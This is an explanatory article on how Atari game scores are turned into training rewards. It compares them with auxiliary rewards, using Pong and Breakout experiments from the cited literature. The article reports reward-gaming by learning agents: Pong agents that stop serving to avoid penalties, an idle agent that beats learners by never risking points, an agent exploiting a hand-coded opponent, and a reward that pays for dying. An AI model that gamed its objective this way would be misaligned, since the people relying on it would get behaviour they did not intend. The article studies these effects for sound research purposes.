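# Auxiliary rewards in Atari games compared with the game score as a training objective

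## How a game's score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers who train agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, usually base the reward on the points the game awards. Those points are the game's *native score*, and a *score reward* is a training reward equal to the change in that score. Researchers have also used *auxiliary rewards*, which are training rewards for anything other than points, such as keeping a ball in play, reaching an unfamiliar screen or pleasing a human judge. Some designers use them because points come too rarely for the agent to learn from, and others because their *intended goal*, meaning what they want the agent to do, is something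 other than a high score.

In Pong, a simple game of table tennis, a designer can reward an agent for keeping the ball alive instead of for winning points. The paddles, the ball and the controls stay the same, but the best way to play may not. An agent rewarded for points tries to end each rally (the exchange of hits between a serve and the next lost ball) with a shot the opponent misses. An agent rewarded for keeping the ball alive has no reason to try that shot and perhaps some reason to avoid it. Comparing the two rewards is less straightforward than this example suggests, because researchers usually alter the score reward in several ways before the agent learns from it.

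### Two games and an emulator

In Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the agent controls the right paddle, and a computer player called the *built-in opponent* controls the left, following fixed, hand-coded rules. The agent gains a point each time the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses a point each time the ball passes the agent's. A match ends when one side has scored 21 points, so the agent's total for a match lies between −21 and +21.

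In Breakout, the agent plays alone, sliding a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Every brick it knocks out earns points, and bricks in higher rows earn more. If the ball gets past the paddle, the agent loses a life and presses a button to serve the next ball. The game ends when the lives run out. Good players dig a tunnel up one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears bricks without the paddle.

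In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the software used in most of this research. It wraps an open-source Atari emulator called Stella and gives every game the same interface: a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 18 possible joystick actions, 60 frames a second, a reward, and a signal that the game has ended. They wanted tasks made by an independent party so that experimenters could not tailor the test to their own methods. The drawback is that the points reflect what a game designer of the period thought would entertain people, which may differ from what a researcher wants an agent to do.

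### The return, and the network that predicts it

At each step the agent observes the screen, chooses an action, and receives a new screen and a reward. Its rule for choosing is its *policy*. The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won on the next step adds 1 to the return. The same point adds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, if it is delayed by 100 steps, and about 0.05 if it is delayed by 300. Losses are discounted too, so a Pong agent that is bound to lose a rally gets a higher return if the loss is delayed by 300 steps (−0.05) than by 100 (−0.37). The score reward alone therefore mildly encourages an agent to prolong rallies, at least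 when it is losing them.

The researcher chooses the discount, which isn't part of the game's rules. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers judge agents on the undiscounted score of a whole game, yet agents generally score higher when they train on the discounted sum. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) accordingly call the discounted return a proxy for the true return in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

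*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described DQN, or deep Q-network, the agent that made Atari a standard test. The network takes in the last four frames it has sampled, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each action: the return it predicts if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest number but occasionally picks at random to explore. Training nudges each prediction towards the reward received plus γ times the best prediction for the next screen. DQN trains on random samples of stored past play because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from reliably. It averaged 20 in Pong and 168 in Breakout, against an expert human's −3 and 31. In Space Invaders it reached only 581, against the human's 3,690. *Human-level control through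 deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to 49 games, and DQN passed 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### From points on the screen to a number

For most games, the Arcade Learning Environment first converts the score into a reward by taking the difference between successive frames. This reward tracks points, which don't always reflect who wins. Pong, for example, has no bonus for winning the match, so a 21–20 win totals +1 and a 20–21 loss totals −1. That gap of 2 is the same as the gap between winning 21–10 and winning 21–12. The reward can also favour not playing. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, an agent that took no action did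 better than any of their learning agents because it never put itself in a position to lose points. Their software can end an episode after a set number of frames, partly because a Tennis agent could otherwise refuse to serve forever.

The next step is frame skipping. Mnih and colleagues had the agent choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it on the frames between, which gives 15 decisions per second of play. This saves computation and, as Hessel and colleagues explain, makes actions easier to rank because each one has a larger effect. But the agent reacts more slowly and can miss things. In Space Invaders, the blinking lasers were invisible at one frame in four, so the 2013 agent used one frame in three for that game.

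Skipping frames also makes the discount cover more playing time. Because γ applies once per decision, the 100 steps in the earlier example last nearly seven seconds instead of less than two. Even so, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent with γ = 0.99 only optimises rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. According to the Farama Foundation, Pong currently defaults to a skip of four frames and a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one. Machado and colleagues proposed these "sticky actions" because the console has no randomness of its own, so an agent could otherwise score well by memorising a sequence of moves.

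The step that changes the reward most is clipping, in which DQN replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. DQN clips rewards because scores differ enormously in scale between games, and a learning rate that suits rewards of 1 will make training unstable with rewards of 1,000. Across 57 games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that the typical size of the training gradients varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by almost four with clipping.

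After clipping, a 10-point event and a 500-point event both give a reward of +1. Suppose a cautious route through a game offers ten events of 10 points and a bold route offers one event of 500. The bold route earns 500 points to the cautious route's 100, but its clipped reward is only 1, compared with 10. The agent therefore learns to score often, regardless of how many points each event is worth. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where every reward is already +1 or −1. In Breakout it removes the extra value of the higher bricks, although digging a tunnel through the wall still brings a lot of reward because the ball then breaks many bricks in quick succession.

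Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested how clipping affects behaviour by training one agent on clipped rewards and another on unclipped rewards with Pop-Art, a method that keeps rescaling the learning targets to a manageable size. In Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. But in Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher. The Pop-Art agent rushed to shoot the mothership for its large bonus and moved on to the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer style produced more points, but over a longer period than either agent's discount factor could account for. A training reward closer to the game score therefore does not guarantee a higher game score. Across all 57 games, the Pop-Art agent matched or beat the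 clipped agent in 32, and the median difference was 0.4%.

The games themselves probably explain part of that near-tie. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards regardless of size happens to suit many Atari games, though it may not suit other tasks. Many later agents dropped clipping. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method that became dominant among them, used in the record-setting Agent57, compresses the learning targets with a squashing function, so that large returns shrink more than small ones but stay larger.

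The last alteration changes where an episode ends and leaves the reward as it is. DQN's target is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, except on the final step of an episode, when it is the reward alone. Moving the end of an episode therefore changes the training targets. Bellemare and colleagues ended an episode when the game was over. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues ended each training episode at the loss of a life but still evaluated the agent on whole games.

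In Breakout, for example, the trained network predicted a return of about 17 when it was still clearing the lowest bricks. If the agent loses the ball at that moment, the episode stops and the target drops to 0. Standard DQN training on Breakout therefore imposes a heavy penalty for losing the ball, although the reward doesn't include one. Pong has no lives, so losing the ball there lowers the score by one point and play continues.

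Machado and colleagues recommend ending a training episode only when the game ends, because a life counter is game-specific information and its benefit is doubtful. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) examines a variant in which play continues after a lost life but the learning algorithm treats the loss as the end of an episode. After testing three games, the paper concludes that results with and without life information are not comparable. The end-of-game signal can also act as a hidden reward for an agent that never receives the score.

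### Atari as a test in 2026

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 games to test general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The emulator pauses while the model looks at recent frames and writes out one to ten actions, and each run covers 30 seconds of play. The model's weights do not change during play. Instead, the model gets feedback through a sentence in the prompt, which reports that it received a positive or a negative score, or that it lost a life. Like a clipped reward, this feedback gives the sign of the score change but not its size. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score in Breakout from 1.5 to 2.3, largely because the notice of a lost life prompted the model to serve the next ball. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no measurable gain. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on a single game ranked first in 14 of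 the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could compare them with the vision-language models, though the models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. The game's native score also needs careful interpretation here. When runs lasted until the game was over, adding one sentence that urged Gemini 2.5 Flash to avoid being hit in Phoenix raised its average score from 177.9 to 195.4. Fu and colleagues fixed the length of every run partly for that reason.

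### Where an auxiliary reward can enter

A designer who wants a Pong agent to keep the ball in play can reward this in three ways. The most drastic is to replace the score reward, for example by giving the agent +1 each time it returns the ball and nothing when either side wins a point. The game's score then has no direct influence on learning, and any matches the agent wins are a by-product of returning the ball.

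A milder option is to add the auxiliary reward to the score reward, so that the agent trains on s + βa, where s is the score reward, a the auxiliary reward and β a weight. If an agent playing Pong gets an auxiliary reward of 1 for each ball it returns, then at β = 0.1 ten returns are worth as much as one point. If β is too high, the agent may learn to prolong rallies instead of winning. The two-player version of Farama Foundation's Pong adds a reward of −1 when a player fails to serve within two seconds. This penalty stops players from stalling indefinitely, but it also means the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

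The designer can also leave the reward for play unchanged and give the network separate tasks. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues did this with an agent called UNREAL in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). Its main policy learned from the game's reward through A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together from many parallel copies of the game. The same network also learned to change the picture as much as possible in each cell of a 20-by-20 grid laid over the screen. Another output used three frames to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Jaderberg and colleagues drew half of the training examples for this prediction from rewarding moments, however rare those were in play.

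UNREAL trained the grid policies only to make the shared layers of the network represent things the agent can affect, and never used them to choose a move. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such tasks as shaping the features that the network extracts without directly affecting the policy. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of human performance, ahead of plain A3C, and was less sensitive to the choice of training settings. The median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores account for much of that average.

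In tests on three-dimensional mazes, Jaderberg and colleagues found that an auxiliary task of learning to control the pixels helped the agent more than learning to predict their changes. Learning to reproduce the image left the agent worse off than having no auxiliary task, which they attributed to the network focusing on scenery. In Pong, a separate task of keeping the ball in play might help the network learn to track the ball sooner, while the policy that moves the paddle would still learn from points.

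## Pong with a penalty for losing the ball

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) replaced the score reward itself rather than giving the network a separate task. They put a DQN agent on each paddle, with no built-in opponent, and varied only the reward for putting the ball past the other player. With the usual reward, the agents hit the ball about seven times per point. When both players received a penalty for every lost ball, they hit it several hundred times and also stopped serving.

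### One adjustable reward

Tampuu and colleagues chose Pong partly because both players move at once (two-player Breakout alternates turns) and partly because DQN already played it well. Each agent had its own network, with the design and settings of the 2015 DQN. Both agents saw the whole screen, but neither had a model of the other or could communicate with it. At each step an agent could move up, move down, stand still or press fire. After a lost ball, play resumes only when the player who scored presses fire to serve.

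The player who loses the ball always receives −1. The player who scores receives ρ, which Tampuu and colleagues set to nine values between +1 and −1:

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary score reward. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball is lost, whoever missed it, so neither has any reason to beat the other. In between, an agent's reward is still 1 + ρ higher for scoring than for conceding. At ρ = −0.5, for example, the scorer loses half a point and the other player loses one point. No setting directly rewards *ball retention*, meaning keeping the ball in play as long as possible, and a long rally helps the agents only by delaying a penalty.

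Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 steps each. That makes 12.5 million decisions per agent, or nearly ten days of continuous play at 15 decisions a second. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million steps and then stayed at 5%. After each epoch, Tampuu and colleagues had the two networks play ten games with 1% random actions and read three measures from the emulator's memory:

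- paddle hits per point, which measure ball retention
- wall bounces per paddle hit, which show how sharply the players angle their shots
- serving time per point, counted in the frames the agents see (one in four)

Pong's own score is little help in judging the cooperative agents, because a game still ended when one side reached 21 points. Even a pair that kept the ball in play for hundreds of hits finished with a winner and a loser.

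### Shorter rallies, then far longer ones

After 50 epochs, Tampuu and colleagues measured the following averages, with the spread across the ten games:

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Pong) | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 113.87 ± 40.30 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 147.69 ± 41.02 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 407.64 ± 100.79 |
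| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 433.39 ± 98.77 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 591.62 ± 302.15 |
| −1 (both penalised) | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 393.34 ± 138.63 |

Making points worth less did not at first make the agents keep the ball in play longer. Rallies were shortest at ρ = 0, where scoring earns nothing. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, explains that agents are still opponents at this setting because a player who scores avoids the −1 for conceding. For the same reason, an agent should always try to score at any ρ of 0 or more.

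That explains why the networks compete at ρ = 0, but not why their rallies are shorter than in ordinary Pong. A weaker training signal is a likely cause. At ρ = 1 every lost ball gives both networks a reward to learn from, while at ρ = 0 only the loser gets one. For the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that every scheme gave an equally strong signal. Wall bounces per hit had varied erratically in the 2015 results, reaching 1.11 at ρ = 0.25, but after the rescaling they stayed about equally high for all ρ from 0 to 1. For paddle hits, the 2017 text describes only an abrupt rise near the cooperative end. It places the rise at ρ = 0.75, evidently a mistake for the −0.75 in the figure caption. The dip at ρ = 0 may therefore be due as much to the size of the rewards as to any change of strategy.

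When ρ is negative, the best outcome for both players is a rally that never ends, since neither is penalized. But each agent learns only from its own reward. If it expects the ball to go out soon anyway, because the ball is fast or the players are unskilled, it does better to make the other player miss and receive ρ than to miss and receive −1. The difference is half a point at ρ = −0.5, a quarter of a point at −0.75, and zero at −1.

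The incentive to compete thus fades steadily, but the length of the rallies rises slowly from 4.31 to 6.20 paddle hits and then jumps to 409.50. *How friendly is your AI?*, a plain-language account on Robohub by members of the same group, describes the transition as smooth, which doesn't fit these figures.

The sharp increase came from both agents moving to the top edge of the court and sending the ball straight across to each other. A ball on a level path arrives where the other paddle already is, so neither agent has to move to reach it.

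The edge also protected the agents from their own random actions, which still made up one decision in twenty during training. A random move can push the paddle up or down in the middle of the court but only down at the top edge, and the agents moved back up on the next step.

Wall bounces nearly disappear mainly because of this style of play, and to a small extent because the rallies are longer. The serve often leaves at a sharp angle and hits a wall once before either player touches the ball, which raises the ratio of wall bounces to paddle hits more in a short rally. But with seven hits per point in ordinary Pong, that bounce adds only about 0.14 to the ratio. Most of the 0.87 in ordinary Pong must come from angled shots, which Tampuu and colleagues regard as a mark of competitive play.

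The agents did not manage the level rally every time, which is why the spread at ρ = −1 is nearly as large as the average. Some rallies ended after an ordinary number of hits and others went on almost indefinitely, so the average of 654.66 is not typical of either kind. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that reaching the stable pattern may depend on how the ball is served. Choosing an action only on every fourth frame also makes the pattern harder to reach. In the 2017 results, the agents at ρ = −1 found the pattern at some point in every game, but at ρ = −0.75 there were two games in which they never found it.

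### Agents that would not serve

The last column of the table shows that, as a side effect, the agents took longer to serve when ρ was 0 or below. They took around 400 frames or more at each of these values, compared with about 114 frames, or between seven and eight seconds, in ordinary Pong.

One would expect a figure of 400 from agents that never choose to serve. In the test games, 1% of actions were random, and one in four of those would be the fire button, so a random serve occurs once every 400 steps on average, or about every 27 seconds. Tampuu and colleagues also attribute the restarts to random actions.

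Given their reward, the agents were right not to serve. When ρ is 0 or less, neither player can earn a positive reward from a rally, so the player holding the ball has nothing to gain from serving and may lose a point. The intended goal was to keep the ball in play, but the penalty applied only to lost balls, and an agent that never serves cannot lose one. According to Robohub, the agents learned this quickly and developed their long, straight rallies only when forced to serve. The record rallies at ρ = −1 depended on accidental serves, and without random actions a match between such agents would presumably stop for good whenever the serve fell to a player who had learned to hold the ball.

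Serving is a doubtful choice even when ρ is positive. Two equally good players each win half the rallies, so the average reward from a rally is (ρ − 1)/2, or −0.25 at ρ = 0.5. The agents at that setting nevertheless served after about 148 frames. Tampuu and colleagues point out that serving can still be worthwhile at certain moments, such as when the opponent is out of position. The agents may also have been too willing to serve because DQN is prone to overestimating returns. In ordinary Pong, where the expected return for two equal players is about zero, both networks usually predicted about 0.5.

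Designers of later multiplayer environments have tried to prevent stalling. Terry, Black and Santos (2020), in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, found four games in which a player could stall forever by doing nothing: Double Dunk, Othello, Tennis and Video Checkers. They changed the rewards so that a player who stalls for several hundred frames loses the game. In Farama Foundation's two-player Pong, a player who doesn't serve within two seconds is penalized, and the timer then restarts. If Tampuu and colleagues had added that rule at ρ = −1, an agent holding the ball would have received, every two seconds, the same penalty as for losing it, and serving would have become the better choice.

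A designer can also remove the serve so that agents cannot withhold it. In *Cooperative Pong*, a purpose-built version of the game, the ball starts moving from the centre in a random direction, and the game ends when it goes out. The agents also receive a reward for as long as the ball stays in play, which is a different incentive from a penalty at the end.

### Other learners and other partners

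The experiment covers only Pong, and the spread in the table comes from ten games between the same trained networks, so it doesn't show how much the behaviour would vary if Tampuu and colleagues trained a new pair. This gap matters more than usual because each agent was learning while its partner changed. One pair might happen upon the level rally early and settle into it, while another might never find it.

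The experiment in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) is close to a replication. It used the same two-player version of Pong but trained the agents with A3C instead of DQN, and it repeated the training 18 times. A player got +1 for scoring and −2 for conceding. Some agents learned from their own rewards and others from the sum of both players' rewards, which is −1 for every lost ball, whoever loses it, as at ρ = −1.

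The selfish agents, trained on their own rewards, tried to score, while the cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both players' rewards, "gently hit the ball back and forth". In test games of fixed length, the cooperative agents averaged a reward of −1 each and the selfish ones −7. Each lost ball lowers a pair's combined reward by one point, so the cooperative pairs lost about two balls per game and the selfish pairs about fourteen. Long rallies and slow serving both reduce the number of lost balls, so these totals can't distinguish between them. Lerer and Peysakhovich remark that the best joint strategy in their game is not to play.

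They also matched cooperative agents with selfish ones, a case the Robohub article had listed as an open question. The cooperative agent averaged −26 and the selfish agent +13. Thirteen balls lost by the cooperative player and none by the other would produce these scores. Learning to keep the ball in play with a helpful partner does not necessarily teach an agent to return shots meant to beat it.

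As a remedy, Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that switches between the cooperative and selfish policies. It starts by cooperating and uses simulated play to estimate how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Once that gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for a while before trying to cooperate again. It averaged −2 with a copy of itself and −11 against a selfish opponent.

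The choice of training partner also affects agents trained on the ordinary score reward. For the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues matched one of their ρ = 1 agents, which had trained with another learning agent, against a DQN agent trained against Pong's built-in opponent. After 50 epochs, the ρ = 1 agent won by an average of 21–2. Both agents then played four versions of a simple program that keeps its paddle level with the ball. On average, the agent trained against the built-in opponent lost to all four, while the ρ = 1 agent lost only to the fastest, by 1.3 points. Tampuu and colleagues concluded that the agent trained against the built-in opponent had learned to exploit a weakness in it. A high game score in standard Pong can therefore come from exploiting one hand-coded opponent.

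Tampuu and colleagues called their two independent networks the simplest way to adapt DQN to two players, and expected algorithms designed for several agents to do better. In competitive Pong, the gain from such algorithms seems small. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared several algorithms by playing them against one another, with three episodes for each pairing. DRON, which adds a model of the opponent to DQN, did best, but plain DQN was a close second. The paper suggests that a Pong player can do well just by moving its paddle to meet the ball, however the opponent plays. That reasoning may not apply at ρ = −1, where the level rally works only if both agents line up with each other.

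Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) test later multi-agent methods on *Cooperative Pong*, among other tasks, in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*. They consider it a hard test of coordination because the two paddles have different shapes and each agent sees only its own half of the court. Across all their cooperative tasks, many algorithms with leading results on popular team-combat and football benchmarks did worse than standard methods. *Cooperative Pong* is still in use. The *Release Notes* (2026) for PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent environments, list a sixth version in April 2026.

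## Pong with a reward for every frame in play, or for a close match

Tampuu and colleagues' agents put off serving because a rally could only reduce their reward. A designer can instead reward the agent for every step that the ball stays in play. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) tested that reward in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, along with seven others built the same way and three tied to scoring. After nine million training steps, the agent rewarded for keeping the ball in play averaged 229 steps per point but won less than a quarter of the points. An agent rewarded only for scoring averaged 129 steps per point and won more than 60% of them.

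### Eight rewards and three goals

A DQN agent controlled the right paddle. Muszyński and colleagues divided the screen into three strips: behind the opponent's paddle, between the two paddles, and behind the agent's paddle. They assigned each strip a reward of 0 or 1 for every step the ball spent in it. This gives eight possible combinations, which they write as three digits from left to right. For example, 010 rewards the agent for every step the ball is between the paddles, and 001 rewards it for every step the ball is behind the agent's paddle, just after a miss.

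Muszyński and colleagues set three goals and searched for the reward that served each one best, rather than matching rewards to behaviours by hand. The goals were to win as many points as possible, to lose as many as possible, and to make each point last as long as possible, which they call cooperation. They used these goals only to compare agents after training, never as rewards.

The search began with three rewards drawn at random: 000, 001 and 011. A separate agent trained on each for two million steps, then played a 100,000-step test. For each goal, the search dropped the reward whose agent did worst and added two untried rewards. It repeated this after every further million steps. The paper calls this evolution, though it works like a knockout tournament that includes all eight possible rewards. By eight million steps, one reward remained for each goal: 100 for winning, 000 for losing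 and 110 for long rallies.

For comparison, Muszyński and colleagues trained three more agents on rewards tied to scoring. The reward b100 pays 1 when the agent scores, b001 pays 1 when it concedes, and b010 pays 1 on every step when neither player scores. They tested every agent at each million steps from two to nine million, along with a player that moved at random. The table shows the results that bear on winning and ball retention, first averaged over the eight tests and then at nine million steps (9M):

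| What the reward pays for | Won, average | Lost, average | Steps per point, average | Won, 9M | Lost, 9M | Steps per point, 9M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100: ball behind the opponent | 337 | 495 | 122 | 505 | 385 | 112 |
| 010: ball between the paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 | 98 | 338 | 229 |
| 110: ball in either place | 180 | 370 | 187 | 161 | 286 | 223 |
| b100: the agent scoring | 361 | 560 | 112 | 482 | 289 | 129 |
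| b010: nobody scoring | 145 | 525 | 155 | 83 | 559 | 156 |
| Random play | 64 | 981 | 96 | 65 | 975 | 96 |

The number of steps per point is not separate evidence, because it is roughly 100,000 divided by the number of points played. It also includes the wait between points, and even agents that missed every ball took about 72 steps per point. After subtracting those 72 steps, the 010 agent's rallies lasted about 157 steps at nine million and the b100 agent's about 57.

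Withheld serves probably don't explain the gap. The random player could only move up, move down or stay still, yet it kept playing after it won points, so the ball evidently came back into play without a serve command.

### Checking the three winners

The search chose 100 for winning because its agent won the most points, but the goal didn't count points lost. In the test that settled the choice, at eight million steps, the 100 agent won 494 points and lost 499. It outscored its opponent only in the last of its eight tests. The b100 agent outscored its opponent in every test from five million steps on, and at nine million its lead was 193 points, compared with 120 for the 100 agent. Counting points won over a fixed number of steps also favours short rallies. At nine million, the 100 agent won more points than b100 partly because it played 890 points and b100 played 771.

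Muszyński and colleagues have reason to think that 100 is easier to learn from. At three million steps, the b100 agent won no points, kept its paddle low on the screen and rarely hit the ball. They suggest that this is because b100 gives a reward only once per point, while 100 gives one on every step that the ball spends behind the opponent. Points are also rare early in training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that a random Pong agent needs about 2,230 steps on average to see a reward, because only about one attempt in 33 succeeds.

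The comparison does not include ordinary Pong, where the agent gets +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. The b100 reward is given for points won, with nothing subtracted for points lost, so conceding a point only delays the agent's next chance to score. The ordinary reward gives the agent a direct reason to defend as well as score. DQN trained on it averaged 20 out of a possible 21 in the 2013 tests by Mnih and colleagues, so b100 is a poor guide to how well a score-trained agent can play.

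When the goal was to lose, the search selected 000, which never gives a reward and so gives the network no reason to prefer one action to another. The network probably favours one move, leaves its paddle near a wall and misses nearly every ball. Random play loses fewer points because the moving paddle sometimes hits the ball. The rewards 001, 011, 101 and 111 also led to near-total defeat, and at nine million steps all five agents lost between 1,374 and 1,385 points. In the final round, the agent trained with 000 lost 1,382 points, compared with 1,380 for the agent trained with 101.

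Muszyński and colleagues say that 011 and 101 were too confusing for the network to learn, but the agents trained on them may have learned these rewards quite well. Reward 101 is given only while the ball is behind a paddle, and the agent can get it there most quickly by missing. Reward 011 is given everywhere except behind the opponent, so the agent has little reason to return the ball. An agent that has learned nothing also misses, so we can't tell from the number of lost points which explanation is right.

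010 could easily have been chosen instead of 110 for long rallies. Over the eight tests, the 110 agent averaged 187.34 steps per point and the 010 agent averaged 187.29. The 110 agent led by 253 to 181 at eight million steps, when the search ended, but the 010 agent led in five of the eight tests, including the one at nine million.

The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs, so each row of the table apparently describes a single agent. Random play stayed between 93 and 100 steps per point in all eight tests, which suggests that the tests were fairly precise. But the 010 agent went from 228 steps to 181 and back to 229 in its last three tests, so a second run of the search might well have picked a different winner. The broad contrast between 010 and b100 is more reliable, because the 010 agent had longer rallies and fewer wins in every test from four million steps on.

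The 110 reward produces long rallies even though it also rewards the agent for ending one by scoring, and Muszyński and colleagues doubt that a person would have chosen it. The reward is easier to understand as a penalty. Subtracting 1 from the reward on every step lowers every policy's return by the same amount, as long as play continues, so the best policy stays the same. If we ignore the pause between points, 110 then becomes a penalty of 1 for each step the ball spends behind the agent, and 010 becomes a penalty of 1 for each step the ball spends behind either paddle.

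The two rewards therefore differ only in whether the agent also loses reward for the points it wins. Against this opponent, that makes little difference to the length of rallies, because about 84% of the points the 010 agent played ended with its own miss. But the 110 agent won more points, averaging 180 to the 010 agent's 86. A designer who wants long rallies without giving up so many points might prefer 110.

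### Why the two rewards differ before the serve

The same subtraction turns b010 into the penalty that Tampuu and colleagues used. The b010 reward is 1 on every step except when someone scores, so subtracting 1 leaves 0 on ordinary steps and −1 for each lost ball. A reward for each step in play is different because it stops while the ball is waiting to be served.

Suppose that an agent waits D steps before serving and that the rally then lasts T steps. If the only reward is −1 for losing the ball, it arrives after D + T steps, and the return is

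G(penalty) = −γᴰ⁺ᵀ

If the agent instead receives 1 for each step in play, it gets nothing during the wait and then T payments:

G(play) = γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + … + γᴰ⁺ᵀ⁻¹ = γᴰ(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the two returns are:

| Wait before serving (D) | Rally (T) | Loss penalty | Reward per step in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −0.37 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.13 | 23.2 |
| 0 | 200 | −0.13 | 86.6 |

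Both rewards favour the longer rally when the agent serves at once or after any fixed wait D. For a given D, G(play) equals (γᴰ + G(penalty))/(1 − γ), so it rises whenever G(penalty) does.

The penalty and the reward for play differ in how they affect an agent that delays its serve. Under the penalty, holding the ball for 100 steps is worth exactly as much as playing for 100 steps longer, and is easier. Under the reward for play, the same delay reduces the agent's return by almost two thirds. An agent that never serves gets 0 under both, which is the best possible return under the penalty and the worst under the reward for play.

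A small change in the reward's wording can remove this advantage. If the agent is rewarded for every step on which nobody loses the ball, as with b010, it also collects rewards while it waits to serve. The return is then (1 − γᴰ⁺ᵀ)/(1 − γ), and waiting 100 steps before a 100-step rally raises it from 63.4 to 86.6, so the agent would again have a reason not to serve.

The reward for play has a weakness of its own, which a formula for a single rally does not show. In a continuing match, an agent that loses the ball misses only the rewards it would have received before the next serve. If a new ball appeared at once, the agent would miss no reward by losing the old one.

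*Cooperative Pong* deals with this by ending the game when the ball goes out and adding a penalty. Each player receives about 0.11 per step, for a total of 100 over the full 900 steps, and −10 if the ball is lost. At γ = 0.99, discounted future rewards sum to at most about 11, so the penalty nearly doubles the return a player loses when the ball goes out.

Rewards for staying alive can go wrong similarly in other games. For the cooperative mode of Entombed, a maze game, Terry and colleagues wanted to reward two players for how long both survived. They gave each player a point for passing a section of the maze and another whenever a stage restarted. A stage restarts after a lost life, so the players also get a point for dying.

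### A reward for winning narrowly

A designer may also want a close match, for instance to make a computer opponent enjoyable to play against. Muszyński and Wang (2017), in *Happiness Pursuit*, trained agents to win by as little as possible. They tried to model personality using terms from Freud, training selfish "id" agents on the ordinary score reward and "superego" agents on a reward for winning without getting more than one point ahead. Ideally, a superego agent takes turns scoring with its opponent and wins 11–10.

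The game was a modified simple version of Pong, played to 11 points. The paper describes the close-match reward only in outline, but gives totals of 10.5 for an ideal 11–10 win and 3 for an 11–0 win, with a minimum of −6. The score reward instead gives 1 for the 11–10 win and 11 for the 11–0 win.

Muszyński and Wang trained four DQN agents against a hand-coded opponent, one of each kind for each side of the court, because an agent trained on one side did poorly on the other. The close-match agents began to get worse after about four million frames, so the tests used their networks from around that point. The score-trained agents had the full ten million frames. Each agent then played 1,000 test matches without random moves. Subtracting its average score reward from its average points gives the opponent's points:

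| Agent | Matches won | Average result | Score reward | Close-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-trained, left | 100% | 11.00–1.01 | 9.99 | 2.48 |
| Score-trained, right | 100% | 11.00–0.24 | 10.76 | 3.03 |
| Close-match, left | 16% | 8.84–10.53 | −1.69 | 5.09 |
| Close-match, right | 91% | 10.78–6.70 | 4.08 | 4.41 |

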